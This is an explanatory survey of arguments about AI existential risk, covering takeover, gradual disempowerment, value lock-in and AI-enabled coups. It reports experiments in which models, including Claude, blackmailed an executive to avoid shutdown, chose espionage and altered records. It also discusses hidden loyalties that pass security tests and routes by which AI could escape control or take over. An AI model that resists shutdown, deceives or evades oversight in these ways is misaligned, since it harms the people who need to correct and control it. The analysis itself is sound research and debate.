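Suppose that s is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then 1% of such agents would try if their chance of success were 1%, and 90% would try if it were 90%. The third premise therefore becomes more plausible as the fourth does, and an intelligence explosion could strengthen both by giving one system a good chance of defeating everyone else. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many comparable powers, where nobody can hope for complete control.

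Tarsney's reply fills part of Thorstad's gap. It explains why unknown goals would be dangerous when an AI could gain enormous power, but it doesn't show that AI goals will be unknown or close to random. Tarsney acknowledges that he has not defended the orthogonality thesis or the difficulty of alignment, and that AI may have values that make it uninterested in power. An AI that strongly values obeying people would get a high s from cooperating, so it would have reason to seize power only if it were very likely to succeed. How dependably training produces such values is still disputed, and the experiments of 2026 suggest that it does so only imperfectly.

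There is also some experimental evidence about self-preservation in AI models. In its 2025 *agentic misalignment* experiments, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, Claude had access to company emails and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage when they needed it to pursue their goals. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's caveat that it knew of no such case in real use.

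The blackmail looks like instrumental convergence, since a model can't pursue its goals after shutdown. But Anthropic now believes the behaviour came originally from online text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that explanation is right, the models were copying a familiar story, and the experiment only weakly supports the third premise. Imitation could still be dangerous in a capable system. A 2026 follow-up from Anthropic found other failures in simulations, including a model that altered records and one that coached a person acting on its behalf.

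### Whether AI could win, and for how long

An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the order. When agents want different things and will not give way, they come into conflict, and one side's power depends on the other side's weakness.

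An AI would need more than intelligence to win such a conflict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists other conditions for an autonomous AI to threaten humanity's existence: it would need to plan strategically, act without supervision, have access to important systems and keep operating when people try to stop it, and the safeguards around it would have to be weak. A brilliant AI confined to one secure building might still lose. But companies have commercial reasons to give AI agents access to email, money and machinery. AIs can also get access by accident. In the three incidents that Anthropic found in its own review of hacking tests, a configuration error gave Claude access to the real internet.

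If one AI system went wrong, thousands of others might help people detect and defeat it, but only if they didn't have the same fault. Developers use similar training methods, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar misbehaviour in models from different companies, so many systems might well fail together. Copies of one model are even more likely to share a fault.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the gap can help organise questions but can't give a probability. It also shows why the speed of an explosion matters. If AI's abilities grow tenfold while the means of control grow twofold, safeguards that were more than adequate might fail. They might still be adequate if the original margin was large enough, or if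 AI improved them as fast as its own abilities grew.

A defeat would be permanent only if people could not recover from it. An AI that depended on human workers to run power stations and repair its chips would remain vulnerable to strikes, sabotage and its own mistakes. It would be much more secure once robots could do this work. This is one reason the industrial growth that might follow an intelligence explosion matters to the fifth premise.

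### Why a takeover need not mean extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three outcomes, concerning humanity's survival, civilisation and agency. They can overlap, but evidence that AI could cause one is not evidence that it could cause the others.

| Endpoint | What humanity permanently loses | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Every living human being | No group survives anywhere, however remote |
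| Irreversible collapse of civilisation | The capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation | Survivors can never recover that capacity |
| Permanent disempowerment | Meaningful influence over the long-run future | No realistic way to regain influence remains |

Permanently disempowered people might still be healthy and rich. Carlsmith's argument ends with disempowerment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die, so they need to explain why an AI that had taken control would also kill everyone.

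Tarsney mentions two reasons an AI might kill people. It might do so to prevent them from threatening its power, or because its final goals require the materials that people need to live, as in the example of turning the solar system into paperclips. The first reason is strongest during a struggle for control. Once people can no longer resist, killing them would make the AI only slightly more secure, though they might still build a rival AI. The second reason could grow stronger with time, because an expanding machine industry would compete with people for land and energy and could eventually make Earth uninhabitable, even without any intention to kill.

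An AI might also have reasons to spare people. It might need their labour for some years. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. An AI might also have absorbed a little concern for people from its training. That might be enough, because nearly all of the Sun's energy misses Earth, and an AI that could use that energy would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. But an AI with no such concern would have no reason to accept even that small loss. Its industry would also start on Earth, so sparing the planet might delay its expansion when speed mattered.

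Killing everyone would also be physically difficult. People live on every continent and in very different conditions. If a disaster killed 99.99% of a population of eight billion, 800,000 people would survive, 20 times Baum and colleagues' highest estimate of the smallest population that could sustain itself. The survivors might be too scattered to come together, but one sudden disaster would probably not cause extinction. Extinction would require a cause that lasted until it reached the last groups, such as a deliberate campaign against survivors or a lasting change to the environment.

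An AI that killed or permanently disempowered humanity would have to keep its own power stations, mines and chip factories running without people. If it killed everyone before it could do that, it would probably destroy itself as well. An AI therefore seems more likely to kill everyone after taking over than as a way of taking over, although a war for control could still kill enormous numbers of people.

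### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

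Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work. A strike by half of all workers would cost it 40% of its revenue, so it has to listen to them. If AI takes over most work and these taxes fall to 4% of revenue, the same strike would cost it only 2%. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd would also lose their influence if the government could use machines instead.

The losses might reinforce one another. Companies run by AI could become rich enough to influence politicians, leading them to remove rules that protect human jobs. AI-produced news and entertainment could persuade people to accept the change. Each decision to rely more on AI might make sense for whoever made it, because a company that kept slower, more expensive human managers could lose its customers to one that used AI instead.

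This route does not depend on the third and fourth premises. The system as a whole could stop serving people even if every AI did what its owner asked and none sought power for itself, so aligning each AI with its owner would not be enough to prevent this outcome. It could also happen without an intelligence explosion, although faster research would leave people less time to notice it and put more pressure on them to hand over decisions they could no longer make quickly enough.

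People could hand work to AI without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that they may keep the right to make decisions, the ability to replace AI systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Voters could tax the new wealth and share it out while they still had political influence. They could also ask AI advisers to warn them when that influence was declining. If AI systems remained obedient, their owners could in principle take back control of decisions.

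Permanence is therefore the hardest part of this argument to establish. Something would have to stop people from reversing course, such as competition so intense that no country dared to reverse course first, or institutions with enough force of their own to ignore everyone outside them. The slow adoption that Narayanan expects would give people longer to respond, but each company and government would still have incentives to rely on AI a little more. The outcome could also be less extreme than a violent takeover, because people might live comfortably for a very long time even though they could no longer change the world's direction.

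## How values or a regime could be made permanent

No government has lasted more than a few thousand years, and most have fallen far sooner, so anyone who expects rule by AI or by a dictator to be permanent has to explain what would be different. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), the most detailed attempt, argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve almost any set of values, along with an institution devoted to them, for millions of years.

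### Definitions of lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues apply the term to particular features of the world, such as who governs or which religion is dominant. A feature becomes locked in at a certain time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, it is notably uncertain how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, because only "a much smaller set of possibilities" still has a non-trivial probability.

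Suppose twenty forms of government each have a 5% chance of prevailing in the end. If a war leaves two of them with a 49% chance each, it has largely locked in the form of government, even though nobody knows which of the two will win. The definition does not specify whose uncertainty counts. In Greaves's example of a secret lock-in, the resistance still thinks it can win, so what counts must be the uncertainty of someone who knows the relevant facts.

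Global value lock-in is a special case. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside that set.

Definitions of lock-in disagree about a dictator who could hold free elections tomorrow but whose character makes it almost certain that he never will. Formation Research's *What is Lock-In?*, a survey of definitions, quotes Ord's description of a world that none of its people want but whose structure makes it "almost impossible for them to coordinate to change it". This describes only one of Ord's categories. Another, enforced dystopia, covers a world that a small group imposes on everyone else. As a general test of lock-in, the quoted description would exclude the dictator's regime, because he could change it with one order.

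For this reason, the philosopher William MacAskill rejects definitions that require escape to be impossible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he treats rulers who could change their minds, but don't, as some of the central cases. He instead uses the concept of persistent path-dependence, which covers effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. The dictator's rise to power could meet all three conditions. It would also count as a lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, since a well-informed observer would become much less uncertain about the future of elections.

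Formation Research defines lock-in as a feature staying the same, within reasonable limits, for a long time. This correctly includes the dictator, but it also includes the pyramids of Giza, and it misses events that determine where a changing society will end up. MacAskill's example is either the United States or China becoming dominant after superintelligence is invented. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future is. Finnveden and colleagues' definition seems the most useful of these, although, as MacAskill points out, it doesn't clearly distinguish lock-in from other events with lasting effects.

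### Why earlier regimes fell

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky asks what stopped them and which of those obstacles technology could remove. The table combines his list with MacAskill's.

| Cause of change | Example | What AGI might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Mary I of England burned Protestants, and her successor Elizabeth I outlawed Catholic Mass | Extend the ruler's life, or act as the ruler would have wanted |
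| People rebel | Iranians overthrew their monarchy in 1979 | Watch everyone, and replace soldiers who might change sides |
| New technology shifts power | Farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers | Control research, or complete it, so that nothing important is left to invent |
| Nature intervenes | Droughts and epidemics weakened many states | Predict such events and manage their effects |
| Outsiders invade | Vietnam drove Pol Pot from power in Cambodia in 1979 | Help only if one power rules everywhere, or if defence becomes much easier than attack |

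Karnofsky adds that most governments today don't want to freeze their societies, because voters expect them to make life better. He thinks this could change once few improvements remain. A society would also have to keep choosing to stay open, while a few years under a government that wanted permanence might be enough to achieve it.

MacAskill argues that constant upheaval in the past does not mean upheaval will continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends in one slot. This is a fair warning against simple extrapolation, but the ball stops because of friction, so the analogy helps only if something will similarly slow social change.

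Karnofsky is "far from confident" about lock-in. He used the idea in a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and he calls his original treatment of it pretty hand-wavy. He thinks most of his argument would hold without lock-in, since this century might still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. *AGI and Lock-in*, which appeared after he wrote this, supplies much of the missing detail in three steps: preserving values, acting on them faithfully, and preventing anyone or anything from interfering.

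### Preserving values without loss

Early societies could pass on their values only by word of mouth, which corrupted them. Writing was more reliable, but writers couldn't leave instructions for situations they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a whole mind and ask it what to do. The mind might be a detailed computer copy of a human brain or a new AI built to hold certain values. MacAskill compares consulting such a mind to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

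A stored mind is digital information, so computers can protect it from decay by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose that a mind takes up a trillion bits, the ones and zeros of digital storage, and that each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A computer compares all the copies once a year and resets every bit to the majority value. With an odd number of copies, n, and a yearly chance p that a bit flips, the chance that the majority is wrong is

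$$P = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

For three copies, this is about 3p², or three in a trillion.

| Copies | Yearly chance of a wrong majority, per bit | Expected wrong bits after 1 million years | After 1 trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 430 billion | 500 billion |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 3 million | 500 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 10 | 10 million |
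| 7 | 3.5 in 10²³ | practically none | 35 |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10²⁸ | practically none | practically none |

After a million years, a single copy would have 500 billion wrong bits out of a trillion, making it random noise and almost useless. With nine copies, the data would probably survive for a trillion years without an error. Each extra pair of copies makes errors enormously rarer. Engineers have more efficient methods that use the same principle.

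The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. But if all nine were in one building, a single fire would destroy them, and a saboteur with access to every site could destroy them even if they were spread out. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest keeping copies in so many places that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all. This first step seems the strongest part of the argument, because it extends methods that computers already use.

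### Acting on values without drift

Preserving values achieves little if the officials in charge ignore them. Human officials have their own desires, such as for status and survival, so Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution in which AGI does all the necessary work. The AGI would first need to be aligned with the chosen values. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but suspect people could find an adequate method with enough time and effort. Developers can test an AI in thousands of simulated emergencies, which they cannot do with a human official, and might one day be able to read its thoughts directly.

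This part of the argument fails if alignment fails, but an ordinary human future would then be unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues think that continuing to build more capable AI without solving alignment could instead lead to permanent rule by misaligned systems.

Even an AI that starts out aligned may change as it learns. Designers might be able to store its goals separately from its knowledge, so that new facts wouldn't change the goals. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that AGI will have such a separation. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and AGI may turn out to be similar. Hanson also observes that immortality does not make values stable. Companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but its values also change and it "consistently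 rots".

Besides immortality, one method Finnveden and colleagues describe is resetting the AI. When an important or unfamiliar decision came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which would have had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needed to judge the case. AIs doing routine work could return to a tested state every day. Others that needed long experience could be supervised by AIs with less experience, which might not understand every action but could block a disastrous one. Hanson's examples are weaker evidence about an institution that can reset its AIs, because a company cannot bring back its founders as they were on the first day.

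Another method is majority voting, which protects against random drift in individual AIs but not against a change that affects them all. Suppose eleven AIs with slightly different experience judge a case, and each has an independent 10% chance of having drifted to the wrong answer. The chance that six or more are wrong is about 0.03%. But if there is also a 1% chance that some new idea misleads all of them in the same way, the chance of a wrong decision is at least 1%, however many judges there are.

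Concepts are a harder problem, because their meaning can become unclear even when nothing has corrupted them. Suppose an institution's founders told it to make all decisions democratically, with one vote per person, and someone later makes a million digital copies of herself. The original AI has never considered whether she gets a million votes. A fresh copy of that AI has to learn what digital people are before it can answer, and its answer may depend on who explains them and how.

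Finnveden and colleagues suggest explaining such questions to several copies in different ways and letting them debate. This could reveal that the answer depends on the explanation, but not which answer is faithful to the original values. They admit that the desired behaviour may sometimes remain unclear. A cautious institution could then choose a tolerable compromise or keep its AIs away from troubling ideas. In the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy or even technology, but if it halted technology too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

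An institution could last for millions of years while its founders' words came to mean something they would not have recognised. Its values would still be locked in to the extent that the range of possible interpretations had narrowed. A simple prohibition, such as a ban on building a certain weapon, seems much easier to preserve than an ideal like democracy or justice.

Inquiry could also weaken lock-in by making values converge. Finnveden and colleagues allow that all institutions that take philosophy seriously might eventually reach similar conclusions, for instance if there are moral facts to discover. Many different sets of values could then be preserved only in institutions that refused to investigate certain questions. This suggests, uncomfortably, that dogmatic values might be the easiest to make permanent.

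### Preventing disruption

For the third step, Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. Natural disasters seem manageable. Those large enough to threaten civilisation are rare, and most of their worldwide damage would come from dust that blocked sunlight for a few years. An AI civilisation could prepare by building power stations that don't depend on the Sun. Over billions of years, it would have to move into space as the Sun expanded.

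AI systems loyal to the institution would vastly outnumber its human opponents. The institution might not need to monitor everything people did, but it would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power of similar strength, or escaping to settle parts of space beyond its control.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent. Their best guess is that a dominant institution could also preserve its dominance. They claim a high probability that the whole arrangement could last "at least millions" of years, but call trillions only plausible. These estimates all assume AGI, and they concern what would be feasible, not what is likely to happen. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would choose to create an institution that its creators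 could not later change.

Even the more modest claim requires extraordinary reliability. An institution has a 90% chance of lasting a million years only if its risk of failure averages no more than about one in ten million per year. For a trillion years, the limit is about one in ten trillion. Past success could not demonstrate reliability close to this, since a constitution with a one-in-200 chance of failing each year would still have a 29% chance of lasting 250 years. Confidence therefore has to come from an argument that nothing could go wrong, and such an argument may overlook something.

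Finnveden and colleagues' claim about millions of years also depends on a demanding political assumption, that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that this agreement amounts to near world peace, which he considers utopian while climate change puts growing strain on governments.

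His objection is not decisive, because the assumption describes only a sufficient condition, and one country might also gain dominance by conquest. Hanson replies that MacAskill has offered only one scenario that seems remotely capable of producing such a takeover, in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts that this will happen. The objections therefore make the case for a takeover depend on how fast an intelligence explosion would be and how large a lead it would create, but they do not show that a dominant power would be unable to last once established.

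Schliesser also argues that technology need not make values more uniform. Writing let ideas survive for thousands of years, but it also produced an enormous variety of them. MacAskill compares our time to the Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed in ancient China. Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helped keep the philosophies diverse. He thinks MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions that sustain this kind of pluralism.

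This is a good criticism of anyone who thinks AGI would automatically cause lock-in. It does not conflict with Finnveden and colleagues' main claim, since they also think AGI could preserve many different values. Whether it preserved one set of values or many would depend on how people distributed power.

### Immortal rulers, designed citizens and self-modification

A regime whose rulers never died might not need an AI constitution to become permanent. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate his personality closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could have lasted indefinitely. Life-extending medicine could have a similar effect, and it would give rulers a selfish reason to seek permanence, because they would live to enjoy it.

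But people can change their minds over a lifetime, as Hanson notes, and would have many more chances to do so over a million years. The copies of Stalin might also come to disagree with one another. MacAskill's answer is strong self-modification, the ability to choose one's beliefs and preferences precisely. This would be easiest for digital people, because technicians could edit the code or numerical settings that make up their minds. A religious believer might make his faith immune to any future evidence, and a party loyalist might make her loyalty irrevocable to prove it was sincere. Social pressure could lead ordinary people to do the same.

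Some preferences would be self-preserving. For example, someone who chose to obey a certain teacher, and to keep wanting to obey him, would have no reason to undo the choice later. However, rulers who made themselves unable to learn from evidence would be at a disadvantage against rivals who could still learn. This kind of self-modification therefore seems safe for a regime mainly when it has no serious rivals.

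Rulers could also design the people they govern. MacAskill thinks that most new beings after AGI will probably be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship would not need secret police if it knew that no citizen would ever want to rebel, and its citizens might sincerely support it.

If parents could pass on their own morality perfectly, values could become entrenched even in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it would end once children held exactly the same values as their parents. Nobody would have to seize power, and each parent might only be trying to raise a good child. Unlike the AI-run institution, this mechanism needs no central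 plan, but it would entrench values much less thoroughly if parents disagreed about what to pass on.

MacAskill also expects disruption from new technology to fade. At technological maturity, when nearly everything that can be invented has been, no discovery could overturn the balance of power. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid losing power by mistake. Finnveden and colleagues suggest these conditions might stabilise the world's values even without much deliberate effort, if people were immortal and AI could serve any set of values equally well.

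### Turning ten years of power into a million

A regime wouldn't need all these technologies when it first took power. Suppose a world government could very probably stay in power for 10 years. It might use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more, and so on. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone had the means to make a regime permanent.

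How well this works depends on the chance of failure at each stage. If every stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would need 17 stages to last more than a million years, and its chance of completing them would be about 17%, which is high for so long a period. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at every stage, about 81% of such governments would never fall. The example assumes that each success makes it possible to secure twice as much time as before. Most rulers in history could not do this, because they grew old and their rivals kept learning.

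A regime's laws and values can also become more rigid over time. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how a group might first secure only its own position and later fix particular laws or values, without a grand plan at the start. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have begun such a process. The liberal values in the US Constitution have survived in modified form for more than two centuries. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future.

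### Competition and contact with aliens

Karnofsky considers competition the source of change most likely to survive. A government with complete control at home might still have to change its society to keep up with rivals abroad. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies usually won when the two fought over territory.

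Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent this: a world government, strong cooperation among several powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. But a world government might last a very long time without being permanent. If it ruled for a million years and Earth remained habitable for a billion, it would govern for 0.1% of that time, and competition could shape the rest.

Countries might cooperate through treaties that AI enforces. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police machines to obey a treaty, if each could inspect the other's machines well enough to confirm that they would obey it. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows why inspection is hard. Contestants had to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked honest to expert reviewers but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program changed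 how much data it analysed, so that an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling a weapon while keeping the real one. AI might get better at both finding and inventing such tricks.

The remaining condition may be easier to meet in space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first occupies one could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies. The original division of space might then determine the balance of power permanently, whether the first settlers claimed the stars, the richest buyers won them at auction or governments divided them by treaty.

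Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers, perhaps including the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farming peoples could not yet reach them by sea. This is a small-scale precedent, but the protection lasted only until ships improved. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence over attack, and no one can yet test weapons and defences that would have to work between stars. MacAskill's conclusion about space depends heavily on the answer.

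Competition could also lock in important features of the future. Karnofsky distinguishes a world in which governments make whatever they like permanent from one in which competition fills the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings, who do little except gather resources. The second world would change constantly, but its general character would be predictable. By Finnveden and colleagues' definition, its most important features could be locked in even if nobody chose them.

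Contact with aliens sets another limit. Hanson expects any power that dominates Earth's civilisation to meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues also make an exception for aliens, who might already be stronger at first contact. If Hanson's date is right, it doesn't affect the claim about millions of years but casts serious doubt on the one about trillions. Aliens might be unable to conquer well-defended star systems, but that again depends on the unknown balance between attack and defence. Even a billion years would be about 3,000 times as long as our species has existed, so this limit would do little to help people living under a cruel regime.

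### Stability that protects good institutions

The same methods could protect institutions that most people value. Finnveden and colleagues argue that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default, but says human rights might be worth locking in. An AI-enforced ban on weapons of mass destruction could prevent a war that would destroy every institution.

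One argument against making today's values permanent is that past generations could have done the same with theirs. Many societies once thought slavery acceptable, and locking in their values would have been terrible for everyone born afterwards. Formation Research therefore suggests fixing only rules that keep other things open to change, such as a rule that nobody may ever ban criticism. In the 2022 book that Hanson reviews, MacAskill uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the idea that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

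Hanson thinks this remedy could cause the problem it is meant to solve. A central power strong enough to stop countries from outcompeting one another, or to keep the world stable for centuries of moral reflection, might also be strong enough to make its own values permanent. He guesses that regulation by such a power would make values converge much faster than competition would. A treaty could reduce this danger by covering only a few subjects and expiring after a fixed period unless members renewed it, but it would then give less protection against a country willing to wait for it to expire.

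## Superintelligence under human command

Obedient AI could help a regime gain power as well as keep it, possibly for millions of years. If developers solve alignment in the sense that AI does what its owner asks, the remaining danger comes from what the owner wants and from what rivals do because they fear the owner.

### Coups with few accomplices

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power and wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and any of these people might refuse or reveal the plan. If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 8%, compared with 77% if the plot needs only five people.

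Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI would remove this dependence on human cooperation, even in established democracies. In the most direct route to a coup, a head of state or military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure. Once AI did enough of the work, nobody's refusal could stop him. The military would not have to automate everything, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

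The leaders of an AI company could train AI to be secretly loyal to them. Military robots trained this way might pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought them. An intelligence explosion would make this more dangerous, because AI that builds its own successors could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. Two generations later, every AI system capable of helping an inspector might have the same loyalty.

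A small group could also keep the best AI for itself. If a few executives or officials had sole use of systems that were superhuman at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, they could build power until they were ready to act. A lead of a few months could be enough if research was moving fast, though they would still need a way to turn plans into physical force.

Automation alone would not make coups easier. AI that refused unlawful orders might be more dependable than the soldiers of 1991, who could have obeyed or refused, and AI advisers working for a parliament could help it notice a plot. The danger comes from AI that takes instructions from one person and has no other limits. Governments also have to give AI control of weapons before anyone can use it to carry out an armed coup. In February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman said the department did not want autonomous weapons that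 operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Military competition could put pressure on that policy, since requiring a human to approve every shot slows the weapon down.

### From one country to the whole world

To gain lasting control over everyone else, a leader who took over one country in a coup would also need that country to dominate the world, which it might do through economic growth alone. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows 30% a year because AI and robots do most of its work, while the rest of the world grows 3%. It would produce 90% of world output after about 14 years and 99% after about 25. By then, the other countries would be about twice as rich as before, but they would have little hope of resisting its demands.

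The gap in growth rates would have to last, however. If the other countries learned to grow at 30% after five years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 52%. They could also use their leverage early on, since the supply chain for advanced chips runs through several countries, any of which could refuse to sell. A leader far enough ahead might find ways around such an embargo, but it would be vulnerable during the first few years.

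A company could outgrow its own government in a similar way. If its AI did most of a country's research and ran much of its industry, ministers would depend on the company for advice, tax revenue and weapons. But the government would still have the police and the army, so it could arrest the directors or take over the data centres unless the company already controlled the machines that would carry out those orders. A company therefore seems most dangerous when it supplies the military's AI or has supporters inside the government.

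### Deterrence through sabotage

Rival governments might sabotage a leading country's AI project before that country could dominate them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) around this idea, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A country that saw a rival bidding for sole control of superintelligence would have reason to sabotage the project because the rival could use the AI to dominate everyone, or could lose control of it, in which case the AI might harm everyone.

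Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. As a last resort, a country could bomb the data centres. Large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage, so Hendrycks and colleagues think major powers already have the means to sabotage them. If each government knows that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack, each should be deterred from making one. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not calling for attacks. They also propose ways to make it more stable, such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

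"Superintelligence Strategy" compares Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that discouraged the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a government has to attack based on what it thinks an unfinished project will achieve. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, to estimate how fast its models were improving. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information, and an explosion driven by better algorithms could happen without changing how the data centres looked from outside.

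*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising, particularly if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close. Deterrence would slow both sides, which the paper describes as better than a race. But it argues that sabotage probably couldn't stop AI progress permanently and that attacks could escalate into war. It also notes that developers may learn to protect their projects against hacking and other covert sabotage, which would leave governments with only missiles to threaten with.

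A calculation with invented figures shows why it would be dangerous for a country to lose the option of a cyberattack on a rival's superintelligence project. Suppose the country counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and a major war as a loss of 200. A cyberattack has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 1% chance of starting a war, so it is worth the risk if the project has more than a 4% chance of leading to domination. A missile strike has a 90% chance of stopping the project but a 30% chance of starting a war, so it is worth the risk only if the chance of domination is above 67%. A government that could still use cyberattacks would act early, with little risk of war, while one that had only missiles would wait until the rival had almost succeeded and would then have a strong reason to start a war.

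MAIM would also do nothing to prevent coups. Even if it worked perfectly and several countries remained independent, a small group could still take over any of them.

### AI takeover and human takeover compared

The table sets out the main differences between a takeover by misaligned AI and one by people whose AI obeys them.

| Question | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power? | One or more AI systems | A person, company or state |
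| Do humans survive? | Perhaps not, since the AI may have no use for them | Some almost certainly do, but the ruler could kill very large numbers |
| Whose values rule? | The AI's, which training produced by mistake | The ruler's, whether kind or cruel |
| Could things still change? | Only if the AI allows it or fails | Yes, if the ruler has a change of heart or leaves power to someone better |
| What would prevent it? | Reliable alignment, close monitoring and a working off switch | Divided control of AI, and AI that refuses to help anyone seize power |

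An attempted human takeover could also end as an AI takeover. One comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who tried to seize power with AI would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power instead. The plotters would have to trust their AI with weapons and secrets, and could not easily ask other people to monitor it. If the AI did hand power back to the plotters, that would at least be evidence that alignment had worked.

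Preventing both kinds would still leave the danger of gradual disempowerment. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on it, told 80,000 Hours that the result would probably look like growth for growth's sake.

### Which would be worse

The usual view is that rule by a human would be less bad than rule by a misaligned AI. Most people value happiness, love and friendship, and a ruler who was already secure and extremely rich would have less reason to mistreat anyone. He might also think about moral questions with the help of superintelligent advisers and come to regret how he gained power. A misaligned AI might not care about moral questions or any of the things that most people value.

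Davidson leans the other way in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He presents it as a rough research note and argues that evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, while developers reward AI for being honest and kind and can watch its behaviour far more closely than any society watches its members. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does.

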